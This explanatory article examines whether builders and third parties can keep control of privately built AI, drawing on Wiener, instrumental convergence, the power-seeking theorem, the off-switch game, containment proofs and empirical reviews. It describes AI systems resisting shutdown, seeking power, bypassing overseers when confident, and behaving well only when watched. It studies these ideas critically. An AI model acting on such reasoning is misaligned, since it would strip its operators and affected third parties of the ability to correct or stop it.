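# Whether people can keep control of AI built for private purposes, and the rules that would govern it

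## What it means to control a machine built for someone else's purposes

Control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system so that it reliably serves goals its controller can set and change. Companies and individuals build AI systems for their own purposes, such as selling subscriptions, running warehouses or trading shares. The builder chooses the purpose and keeps the profit, but when the system goes wrong, the harm may fall on someone else, such as a supplier who shipped goods to fill a mistaken order or a stranger whose records the system deleted. A third party is anyone affected by a system who neither built it nor chose to use it.

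Control of a machine involves three questions, and the answers can differ. Does the system do what its builder wants? Can the builder stop or correct it when it does not? Do third parties have any say in what the system is for, or in how much risk they bear? A junk mail program may do what its builder wants and stop on command, yet still bother a million people who never agreed to hear from it. A prototype robot may have an off switch that works every time, even if it does almost nothing its builder hoped for.

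### The basic terms

A *model* is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which a training process tunes until the outputs are useful. The program that suggests words on a phone keyboard uses a small model. An *AI agent* is a model that someone has given a goal and tools, such as a browser, a password or a payment card, and that chooses its own steps. If a user asks for cheap flights, a chatbot lists them, while an agent with a payment card may book one.

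The *developer* is the company or person that trains or builds the model, and the *operator* is the one that uses it for a purpose. Their relationship is roughly like that of a car maker and a taxi firm, though one company can be both. A *frontier developer* trains models at or near the highest current capability.

*Alignment* is the degree to which a system pursues the goals its developer or operator intends. To use the term precisely, one must specify whose intentions count. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than a hundred experts, allows for those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. *Reward hacking* is meeting the measured target of a task in a way its designers did not intend. A cleaner who is paid for each empty bin does the same if he tips the rubbish behind the shed.

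A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment meant to keep a system's actions from reaching the outside world. It provides protection only while the isolation holds. An *open-weight* model is one whose trained parameters the developer has published, so that anyone can run a copy. The developer cannot recall the parameters once they are published.

### Three accounts of control

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) sorts control by how much judgement the machine exercises. His example is a passenger who says "Please stop the car!" to a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it applies some common sense and pulls onto the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers from its model of the passenger that they need a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the passenger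 gives no order, and the car stops at a gym because it estimates that they could use a workout.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, use "intention-based" for the rest-stop type of control, which Yampolskiy calls "aligned", because that word already has a broader meaning. In their reading of his list, literal obedience is dangerous, but the more latitude a machine has to interpret orders, the harder it is to predict, and with full delegation the person no longer controls it. They define loss of control as a failure of implicit or intention-based control, the middle of the list, which happens when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does.

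Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that researchers worry about losing control without first defining it. They define control as the ability to set goals and achieve them. The goals must be plausibly attainable but not inevitable, so nobody controls the sunrise. They call whoever sets the goal an "entity", which may be a person, a firm or a government, and the means of achieving it a "system". With a thermostat, the entity is the person who wants the office at 20°C and the system is the sensor and the heater.

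The system works in a loop. It senses its surroundings, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses again, including what its intervention changed. To keep control, it must be able to match changes in its surroundings in both strength and speed, a capacity Chin and colleagues call "requisite variety", a term from cybernetics. A heater too weak for a blizzard will not hold the temperature, and neither will a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Chin and colleagues add that the system must be able to change its goals when they fail, and that the goals of its parts must fit the goals of the whole. A delivery company, for example, needs drivers who want to arrive on time. It cannot steer every truck itself, so it influences the drivers through rules and bonuses.

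Yampolskiy's passenger controls, or fails to control, a car. Chin and colleagues focus instead on control of the outcome, and treat the machine as one of several means to it. On this view, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, because an AI disrupts something they depend on. Control is also relative, so a claim about it must specify who holds it and at what level. A firm can lose control of this month's deliveries while keeping control of its long-term strategy.

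The third account comes from regulation, in the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which accompanies the EU's AI Act. Its definition of loss of control, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025), covers the risks that arise when humans can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The definition also lists possible origins, including misalignment, deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed. An inspector could check the abilities to direct, modify and shut down a model one at a time, which is an advantage over the other accounts. But the wording leaves open which humans must have these abilities. The developer of an open-weight model, for example, cannot shut down the copies on other people's machines, while each person running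 a copy can shut down that one.

All three accounts describe control, which people often confuse with alignment. Uuk and colleagues hold that alignment with the developer is sufficient for control but not necessary. A perfectly aligned system stays controllable, but strong enough safeguards may also keep a misaligned one under control. Researchers dispute whether any safeguards would be strong enough for a highly capable system. *Position* (2026), a paper on controllability, claims that alignment alone is not enough. Its evidence is a benchmark called ControlBench, on which agents with alignment training and extra guardrails could still fail when they faced stop signals, conflicting policies or risky uses of tools. The two claims are mostly compatible, because Uuk and colleagues are describing perfect alignment, whereas the agents in the benchmark are only safer on average and can still fail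 when someone needs to stop them.

### Degrees of loss, and two routes to it

"Loss of control" can mean anything from a chatbot ignoring an instruction to human extinction, so a scale is useful. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built one in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025). They reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four prominent definitions, and were able to estimate a monetary cost for 12 of them. They plotted those 12 on a graph by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both preventing the system from doing anything further and stopping the damage it has already set in motion.

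They distinguish three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is relatively easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here. In one, an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure, hospitals and ports slow to a crawl, and recovery drags on after people pull the machines offline.
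- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as an event can be. The remaining four scenarios all end in human extinction.

Stix and colleagues draw the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion in damage. They started from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event once losses reached $1 billion, and they adjusted that figure for inflation. They use "loss of control" only for events above the line because, they say, none of the concrete scenarios in the literature falls below it.

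The scale is useful, but the graph behind it is rough. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that, lacking separate figures, they used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so the graph cannot show a small harm that nobody can stop. The dollar threshold also suits a national security office better than a bystander. If a thousand families lost a million dollars each, the event would still count as a deviation. Stix and colleagues also accept that some deviations may be early warnings of worse events, and that it may be hard to identify when control was lost. A broader definition works better for asking who is harmed by private systems. Under this definition, loss of control is any case in which a system acts outside what its controller can direct or stop, from a brief deviation to a permanent loss, with the degree stated each time.

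The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report defined loss of control more narrowly than the Code does, as systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Yoshua Bengio chaired both the report and one of the working groups behind the Code, so the two definitions did not come from entirely separate groups. The report also distinguished two ways of losing control. In *active* loss of control, the system behaves in ways that undermine human control, for instance by evading a monitor or resisting shutdown. In *passive* loss of control, people stop exercising meaningful oversight. They hand decisions to the system because competitors are doing so or because it has been right so often, and in time the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to check.

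The word "active" does not imply that the machine has an inner life. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities only by outputs and their effects. The passive route requires no misbehaviour by the machine, which makes it harder to detect in a laboratory. Uuk and colleagues leave it out of their review of the experimental evidence and focus on systems that resist correction, because recovery from those would be hardest.

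### A purchasing agent that overspends

Suppose a chain of bakeries rents a model from a large developer and gives it a company card to use as a purchasing agent. The owner gives it one standing order, which is never to let the shops run out of flour. The chain normally spends $20,000 a month on flour, but nobody tells the agent this. On Monday the agent finds a news report of a poor harvest, and by Thursday it has ordered $90,000 worth of flour. The bookkeeper notices the bank balance, and the owner withdraws the card, which stops the agent from placing more orders. The chain still pays Friday's wages late. A mill that hired a night shift to fill the order has half of it cancelled, and a rival baker cannot buy flour that week.

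On Yampolskiy's account, whether the owner had control depends on which kind he thought he had. He had explicit control, because the agent followed the order exactly. Implicit control failed, because anyone with common sense would have questioned buying four and a half months' supply of flour. Intention-based control also failed, because the owner wanted bread on the shelves and money for wages. If he had told the agent to do whatever was best for the business, he would have delegated the judgement, and his complaint would be that the agent judged badly. The definition that Uuk and colleagues use concerns the developer's control instead, and the developer may be fully able to predict and steer the model without ever hearing of the bakery.

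Under Chin and colleagues' framework, the company lost control of its spending from Monday to Thursday, even though the agent obeyed and the off switch worked. The owner's only sensor was a bookkeeper who checked the account every few days, while the agent could place an order in a minute. The goal the owner gave the agent also conflicted with the larger goal of staying solvent. The owner kept control at a higher level, since he still decides what to bake and whether to use an agent at all. The mill lost control of its production plan to a machine it had no dealings with except as a seller.

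Of the abilities the Code names, shutdown worked at the first attempt and modification requires typing in a spending cap, so only the ability to "reliably direct" is in question. Stix and colleagues discuss a similar real incident. A user told Operator, an OpenAI agent, just to find the cheapest option, and it bought the item without asking, although OpenAI had trained it to seek consent before irreversible steps. They concede that a literal reader could call this loss of control under the Code. But they argue that the drafters cannot have meant this, because the Code treats loss of control as a systemic risk, meaning one that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. This reading is persuasive. The European Commission also says that the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, which do not include a bakery.

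The same four days count as a success of explicit control, a loss of control over spending, and probably nothing under the Code. On the severity scale, they are a tiny deviation. If 20,000 businesses ran the same model with the same careless instruction on the evening the harvest report came out, and each overspent by $70,000, the total would reach $1.4 billion, the threshold for bounded loss. Yet every owner could still withdraw a card on Thursday, as before. The dollar threshold measures accumulated harm, not how much control any one person has kept.

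The size of the bill also depended on the agent's permission to pay, which is not part of the model. Without that permission, the agent would have produced a bad shopping list but spent nothing. Bengio and colleagues list three features of the setting that bear on the risk: how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI has for affecting the world, and what it is authorised to do.

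### Why the builder's control is not everyone's safety

With every fault in the story fixed, the agent reads intentions well, respects a cap and stops on command. The owner, who has also seen the harvest report, tells it to buy up the local flour before his rival can, and it does so within budget. The owner has complete control of the agent on all three accounts, but the purchase leaves his rival's shelves empty.

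*Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) defines control of a system as the ability to influence it towards the states one desires, and says this is not sufficient for safety because people often make unsafe choices themselves. Yampolskiy goes further. He argues that people in control can issue contradictory or malicious orders, while a machine with the authority to overrule them has taken control away, so neither arrangement provides both control and safety. The bakery example does not support so strong a conclusion, since in ordinary life owners often command machines within limits set by a law or a contract. It does show that a better off switch would not have helped the rival, because the owner did not want to press it.

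The same conflict can arise between a developer and its customers. Uuk and colleagues note that alignment with the developer may reduce a user's control, as when a model refuses an instruction that its training rules out. Such a refusal protects a third party if the instruction was to harm somebody, but if the developer was protecting only its own business, the user loses some control without any benefit to a third party.

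Engineers who work on aircraft and other dangerous machinery use a method that makes these choices visible, and Barrett and colleagues apply it to AI. Under this method, safety means keeping a system within set bounds, or "safety constraints", and an AI can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still contribute to an accident. The analysis begins with a list of losses to prevent, and the bounds follow from that list. A bakery's list would include late wages, spoiled flour and perhaps an overdraft. The owner would add harm to the mill's night shift only if he thought of it or if somebody had the power to make him.

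## Theoretical arguments about whether a builder can keep control

The bakery's owner had a working off switch but used it four days late. The mathematician Norbert Wiener worried about this kind of delay in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He was answering a common belief of his day that people could always interfere with a machine they had made. He granted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they build, but they could reach that understanding long after the machine had finished its task.

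Wiener's evidence was a program that played checkers. It reviewed the record of past games and adjusted the weight it gave to each feature of a position. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener compared the operator of such a machine to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because his limbs send back no signals about their position. The operator may likewise have a working switch but not know until too late that he should press it. Wiener wrote that a bottle factory run for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable stock before he learned that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He argued that if people cannot step in once a machine has started, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

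The disaster Wiener described requires a machine that is too fast to correct and has a purpose different from what its owner wanted. If the machine is slow, the owner has time to change its purpose. Wiener did not argue that a machine would resist the change, though later writers did. He came closest when he observed that a master wants a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but cannot fully have both.

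### Why different goals call for the same means

Stephen Omohundro, in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in 2012, argued that machines with very different goals would have reason to do some of the same things. The argument, which goes by the name of *instrumental convergence*, runs as follows:

1. A system picks its actions according to how far it expects them to advance some goal.
2. Almost any goal is easier to reach if the system keeps running, holds resources such as money and computing power, and goes on pursuing that goal rather than another.
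3. A system capable enough to predict this will tend to pick actions that secure those things, whatever its final goal is.
4. A person who tries to switch the system off or change its goal threatens them, so the system will tend to act against the attempt.

An AI system can try to preserve itself without fearing death, because it can't achieve its objective if it is shut down. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put it in 2016 as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Uuk and colleagues use "power-seeking" to mean only that a system acquires resources, preserves itself and resists interference because these help with nearly any objective.

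The second step is hard to dispute, but the others are less secure. The first describes an idealised system, and a model that has learned to imitate human writing and please its users may fit the description only loosely. The third leaves out the risks of acting this way and how little an agent may gain. The bakery's purchasing agent could have served its standing order better by opening a second line of credit before the owner took the card away. But an agent that tries this may get caught, and one whose task is to buy twenty sacks by Friday has little use for extra credit. The fourth fails if the agent's goal gives enough weight to obeying the owner. The argument therefore identifies a tendency to resist the owner's control, but how strong that tendency is in any actual system remains an open question.

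### What the power-seeking theorem proves

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument using Markov decision processes, a standard model of step-by-step choice. The model has finite sets of states and actions, and a fixed probability that each action leads from one state to another. A *reward function* assigns a number to every state. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an *optimal policy* earns as much reward as possible. Turner and colleagues hold the environment fixed and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

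A small case shows how the proof works. A machine can go left to shutdown, a state it can never leave, or go right and settle permanently in any one of three other states. Four different rewards can be assigned to these four states in 24 ways, and shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them. In the other 18, a machine maximizing its long-run average reward does best by going right. In the general proof, whenever a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping shutdown's reward with that of a state on the right produces another function that makes going right the best choice. The reward functions that favor shutdown therefore never outnumber those that favor going right, and there are fewer of them when the machine has more than one alternative to shutdown.

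Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward an optimal agent could get from there across many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn at random between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two states it can never leave has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws.

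"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves its main theorem for agents that maximise average reward over the long run. For most reward functions, such agents end up in the larger of two similar sets of long-run possibilities. It follows that they tend not to stay in any one given state, whether that is a particular spot on the floor or shutdown. A robot can cross the spot and move on, but it cannot leave shutdown, so it tends to avoid shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, a player caught by a ghost enters a "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other states. Under most ways of assigning rewards, including ones unlike the game's real scoring, the best policy avoids the ghost.

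"Most" here means most rearrangements of the rewards, with each counted equally, but companies do not choose goals at random. A developer who deliberately rewards shutdown on command has picked one of the 6 cases out of 24. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward, but add that one without bad incentives may be hard to find. They also show that optimal behaviour is not power-seeking by definition. In one of their environments, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet the first action is optimal only a third of the time.

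The other assumptions are that the agent sees the full state of its environment, which is seldom true in real tasks, and that its policy is optimal, which is seldom true of trained systems. Turner and colleagues expect their conclusions to carry over to such cases, but they caution that they have not proved that a superintelligent agent would seek power. They also do not know when a policy that gains power in their sense takes it away from anyone else, which is what matters to a third party. The theorem derives the tendency to seek power from the layout of the environment, which counters the charge that power-seeking is merely a human trait that people read into machines. It provides no evidence about which policies training produces.

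### The off-switch game

If a machine with a fixed goal has reason to protect itself, a builder might try to give it a different kind of goal. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues tried to amend a machine's goal so that it would accept shutdown, but at best they made it indifferent between disabling the switch and pressing it itself. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues instead describe a robot that aims to do what is best for its human but is unsure what that is. The robot moves first. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide whether to press the switch.

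Suppose the action is worth +10 to the owner with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4, and only the owner knows which. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it defers to an owner who never makes a mistake, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and deferring is the best option.

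Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that this holds in general when the human is perfectly rational. Deferring is never worse for the robot than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability both to the action being good and to its being bad. The human's decision gives the robot information it lacks, which is useful even if the robot is fairly confident. Being switched off by an owner therefore differs from being struck by lightning, because the owner's decision depends on whether the action is bad.

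But people make mistakes. Suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. She then blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones. The table gives the expected values for different levels of the robot's confidence that the action is worth +10 rather than −20.

| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a faultless owner | Defer to an owner who errs with probability *e* | Deferring stops paying above |
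|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 6 − 14*e* | *e* ≈ 0.43 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 9 − 11*e* | *e* ≈ 0.18 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 − 10.1*e* | *e* ≈ 0.02 |

In the first row, if the owner is wrong more than 43% of the time, the robot does better by switching itself off, which is useless but safe. The result at 0.90 confidence is more worrying. Acting at once is worth 7, so if the owner is wrong more than about 18% of the time, the robot does better by acting without asking her. The owner has to be more accurate as the robot becomes more confident, and at 0.99 she has to be right about 98 times in 100. A robot that is certain gains nothing by deferring to a perfect owner and does worse by deferring to one who makes mistakes.

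A machine is sometimes right to bypass the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not give the child an off switch. But an overconfident machine may bypass people when it should defer to them. If a robot puts its chance of success at 0.99 when the true chance is 0.60, it will bypass an owner who errs one time in ten, even though deferring to her would be worth 4.6 on average and acting at once would be worth −2.

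The original paper treats error more subtly than a fixed *e*, by letting the human err mostly when little is at stake. It also assumes that the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring is then

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

where π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is how fast this probability rises as the action gets better, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow the real value of the action. The second is what the robot would lose if interruptions came at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) dropped both the bell curve and the particular pattern of human error, on the grounds that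 neither is usually realistic, and found that for any beliefs and any kind of irrationality the robot's choice depends on just five statistics.

Robots that are less sure of what people want are more willing to wait for permission, but a builder cannot solve the control problem by making them as unsure as possible, because too much uncertainty makes them less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider a designer who sells robots to customers whose preferences she knows only roughly. The robots create the most value when their uncertainty matches the evidence, and excess uncertainty reduces that value more steeply when a robot has many actions to choose from. A company that makes its agents extra deferential therefore gives up some performance, which matters if its competitors do not.

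The game also makes a large assumption, that the builder has already succeeded in giving the robot the aim of serving the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that such a robot would leave its switch alone, but not how to train one. They themselves note another limitation, which is that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants from that source, and then decide for itself.

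The difficulty is more basic for third parties. The game counts value to only one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave a second human to future work. Suppose an action brings the owner 10 and costs a neighbour 30. An owner who ignores the neighbour's loss will always approve the action, and a perfectly deferential robot will carry it out. Her decision is correct by the game's standards. If a law made her pay the neighbour's 30, the action would be worth −20 to her and she would switch the robot off, even though neither the robot nor the switch had changed.

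### Can one program check whether another is safe?

Bostrom sorts the ways of controlling a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human, into two classes. One tries to shape the machine's goals, as the off-switch game does. The other limits what it can do, for instance by isolating it, running it on poor hardware or setting tripwires that shut it down. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues used the theory of computation to argue that no control strategy could be perfect.

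The proof builds on the *halting problem*, which is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever finish. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed independently in 1936 that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program. The usual proof starts by assuming that such a procedure exists. A programmer could then write a program that applies the procedure to its own code, loops forever if the answer is "halts", and halts if the answer is "loops". Either answer would be wrong, so the procedure cannot exist.

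Alfonseca and colleagues reduce the halting problem to the problem of detecting harm, which means showing that anyone who could solve the second could also solve the first:

1. Suppose there is a checker that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program with two instructions. The first is to run T on I in isolation, where it can hurt nobody. The second is to do something harmful.
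3. The new program reaches its second instruction only if T finishes. It is therefore harmful exactly when T halts.
4. Give the new program to the checker. Its verdict reveals whether T halts on I. Since T and I could be anything, the checker solves the halting problem, which is impossible. So there is no such checker.

Alfonseca and colleagues extend this result to superintelligence by assuming that the machine can run any program and has at least one harmful action available. A month later, researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge accepted the proof but disputed its implications in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). They argued that the proof rules out a single procedure for judging every program, while a builder needs to judge only one program and can design it to be easy to judge. Similarly, they pointed out, no procedure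 can settle every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Even Yampolskiy, who believes that powerful AI cannot be contained, concedes that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result only for arbitrary programs. His own case rests more on leaks and on the philosopher David Chalmers's remark that a box that let no information out would be impossible or at least pointless.

The dispute is over whether a very capable machine must be able to run arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues think it must. They argue that engineers can formally verify only highly restricted kinds of program, such as those for scheduling trains, while a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty must take in the state of the world. CSER replies that the problems people care about are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose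 what to work out for reasons, and an engineer could build a machine that never runs arbitrary subroutines. This reply is logically correct but less reassuring about current products, since many AI agents can write new programs and run them.

An operator can cap a program's running time so that it always stops. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) recommends building systems that always halt, because a computation can then answer questions about their alignment. It also says that such a system may still be misaligned. A time limit does little to prevent harm that takes only a second, and a checker would still have to predict how the program's output would affect people.

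The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues also does not rule out a cautious checker that blocks every program it cannot prove safe. Such a checker never lets a harmful program through, but it blocks some harmless ones too. It therefore fails their definition, which calls a machine containable only if a control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and allows it to act otherwise. The operator loses the use of whatever the checker blocks.

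*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses Rice's theorem of 1953 to state the negative result more broadly. Under the theorem, no general procedure can detect whether a program has a given property of input-output behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it. The paper concludes that no verifier can certify safe behaviour over all inputs for a general AI able to run any program. This conclusion applies to the whole class of such AIs and does not rule out a safety proof for a single machine designed with one in mind. The paper also notes that the theorem does not cover properties of a program's description, such as whether it has at most 100 states, so these can still be checked. Similarly, anyone with access to an agent's settings can check whether it has a payment card, even though there is no general way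 to check whether it will spend wisely.

### Requisite variety and the human overseer

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and another early cyberneticist, found that the number of responses available to a person controlling a system limits how far she can narrow its outcomes. Suppose eight different disturbances can strike the system, she has two possible responses, and giving the same response to two different disturbances leads to different outcomes. She has to use one of her responses for at least four of the disturbances, and those four end differently, so at least four outcomes remain possible whatever she chooses. By Ashby's law of requisite variety, the number of outcomes in such cases is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses, so she would need eight responses to hold the system to a single outcome.

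A human who supervises an AI agent can often only approve an action or stop it. Those two responses cannot be enough if the agent can go wrong in hundreds of ways that call for different remedies. Speed also matters, as in Wiener's problem of the slow operator and Chin and colleagues' example of a thermostat that takes one reading a year. A supervisor who needs a minute to review an action can review 480 in an eight-hour day. An agent that takes one action per second takes 28,800 in that time, so she can review only one in sixty.

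The law is easy to overstate because the second assumption often fails. If stopping the system brings it to the same safe state whatever has gone wrong, one stop button can handle all eight disturbances. This works for a printing press, but stopping a trading program that has bought only one half of a matched pair of shares leaves the firm exposed to changes in the price of that half. An overseer also needs to control only the outcomes she cares about. If a monthly spending cap keeps the bakery's owner solvent, he does not need a separate response to every news report about wheat.

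A builder can improve the ratio by narrowing an agent's permissions, which reduces the number of disturbances it can cause. Automatic monitors also help by making responses more numerous and faster, though somebody then has to control the monitors. *Impossibility Results in AI* also mentions giving the human decision-maker an "undo". This helps where actions are reversible, as they mostly are in a simulation. A business can sometimes make them reversible, for example by holding payments for a day before they go out. The law gives a builder a reason to count what an overseer can actually do, and how often, before relying on one, but it doesn't prove that people cannot oversee a machine more complex than themselves.

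### The case that control is ordinary engineering

Many researchers think these arguments make a practical problem look like a metaphysical one. The best known is Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook for many years. In the 2019 essay "Don't Fear the Terminator", he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that humans evolved the drives to survive and to dominate. Intelligence alone does not produce these drives, they argued, so a machine will not have them unless somebody builds them in. In a debate that year with Russell and others, LeCun added that people clever enough to build a very capable machine would hardly give it a crude objective with no safeguards.

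LeCun's view has considerable merit. Engineers routinely predict what particular programs will do, as CSER points out, and they can write code to be easier to verify. The theorists' own models also partly support him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an artificial agent, unlike an employee, starts with no interests of its own that conflict with its principal's. Conflict arises because nobody can specify the right behaviour for every situation in advance, a problem they compare to the gaps in a commercial contract. Businesses regularly deal with such gaps by amending the terms after something goes wrong.

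LeCun's point about evolution does not answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which does not depend on inherited drives. Even a robot with no drive to survive has a reason to avoid being switched off if its goal is to fetch coffee, because it cannot do so once it is off. LeCun's point about safeguards is better, because it disputes that what holds for an arbitrary goal also holds for the goals companies actually choose. Turner and colleagues do not dispute that those choices matter, but they doubt that good goals are easy to find.

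Two features of AI systems weaken the comparison with other engineering. First, verification works best on code that someone deliberately structured, whereas a trained model's behaviour comes from parameters that nobody set by hand. Second, engineers learn from failures, so the early ones must be visible and small enough to survive. If a purchasing agent overspends on flour, its owner can see and correct the mistake. Engineers could not learn this way from a system that behaved well whenever someone was checking and differently at other times. Neither LeCun's argument nor Turner's theorem establishes whether developers will build such systems.

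### What theory alone can settle

A proof can show that something is impossible for every machine, which no number of tests could do. According to *Impossibility Results in AI*, a survey of such proofs, the most damaging ones rule out perfect guarantees of safety. A company that claimed its tool could certify any AI agent without error would be wrong, and nobody would need to try the tool to know it. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate answers from a checker may be adequate, with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero.

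How much a small error rate matters depends on how often the agent acts and how serious the harm is, and the mathematics doesn't determine either. If an agent does something harmful once in a million actions, and customers use it for a million actions a day, the chance of at least one harmful action in a day is about 63%, assuming the failures are independent. That may be acceptable if the harm is a misdirected email, but it probably isn't if the agent has access to a hospital's systems, where the patients may have had no part in choosing the error rate.

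The arguments about what a machine would tend to do are harder to settle. Uuk and colleagues argue that their review of tests on systems released up to mid-2025 does not disconfirm the theoretical case for loss of control, partly because the tests have gaps in validity and partly because the behaviour may appear only at higher levels of capability. This is reasonable, but if proponents answer every negative result by pointing to a more capable machine, they need to specify roughly how capable, or the theory stops making predictions. The theorem on power-seeking sets no such level, since it describes agents that are already optimal.

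The models help identify what to measure. In the off-switch game, whether the machine should ask its owner before acting depends on how often the owner is wrong and how far the machine's confidence exceeds its track record. A company could measure both from a few months of an agent's logs.

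## Controlled tests of whether AI systems stay within instructions

An agent's logs record only the situations its owner has put it in, so researchers stage rarer ones to learn what it would do. They give a model a task, an instruction and an opportunity to break the instruction, then count how often it does. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of this and related kinds and concluded that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so it doesn't mean that the risk is small.

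The studies date from 2024 and 2025 and cover models released up to mid-2025. Several developers have since replaced those models with much more capable ones. The most informative tests of the newer models come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body.

### How the review scores a study

Uuk and colleagues score each study on three kinds of validity. For example, a driving test has *construct validity* if it measures driving skill rather than memory of the route, *content validity* if it includes motorways and parking as well as quiet streets, and *external validity* if people who pass it also drive well with no examiner in the car.

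The review covers eight properties that writers on loss of control consider necessary for it to happen. Some studies bear on more than one property, so there are 25 pairs of study and property. Three of the review's authors independently rated each pair on each kind of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority rating was used. A single "insufficient" makes the study's evidence "speculative". Otherwise, two or more ratings of "reasonable" make the property "highly plausible" if the study found it and "highly implausible" if it did not. Any other combination makes the property "weakly" plausible or implausible. The verdict on each property depends on the balance of evidence across its studies.

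The raters gave identical scores on 60% of the 75 items and split two to one on nearly all the others. After correction for chance, their agreement was only fair on one common statistic (Fleiss' κ = 0.24) but substantial on another (Gwet's AC1 = 0.67). The figures differ because 79% of the individual ratings were "proceed with caution", and κ heavily discounts agreement on such a common rating. The raters also had access to lists of possible flaws drawn up by AI models, so their judgements were not fully independent. A scale used this way can identify very weak studies but does little to rank the rest.

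### The verdicts on the eight properties

The last column of the table shows how far each verdict moves if the raters are stricter or more lenient.

| Property | Meaning | Studies | Verdict | Strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | Planning and acting without help | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative to weakly plausible |
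| Goal misgeneralisation | Pursuing a wrong goal that looked right in training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking | Meeting the measured target in an unintended way | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative to weakly plausible |
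| Situational awareness | Using knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible to weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | Causing false beliefs in pursuit of some other end | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible to highly plausible |

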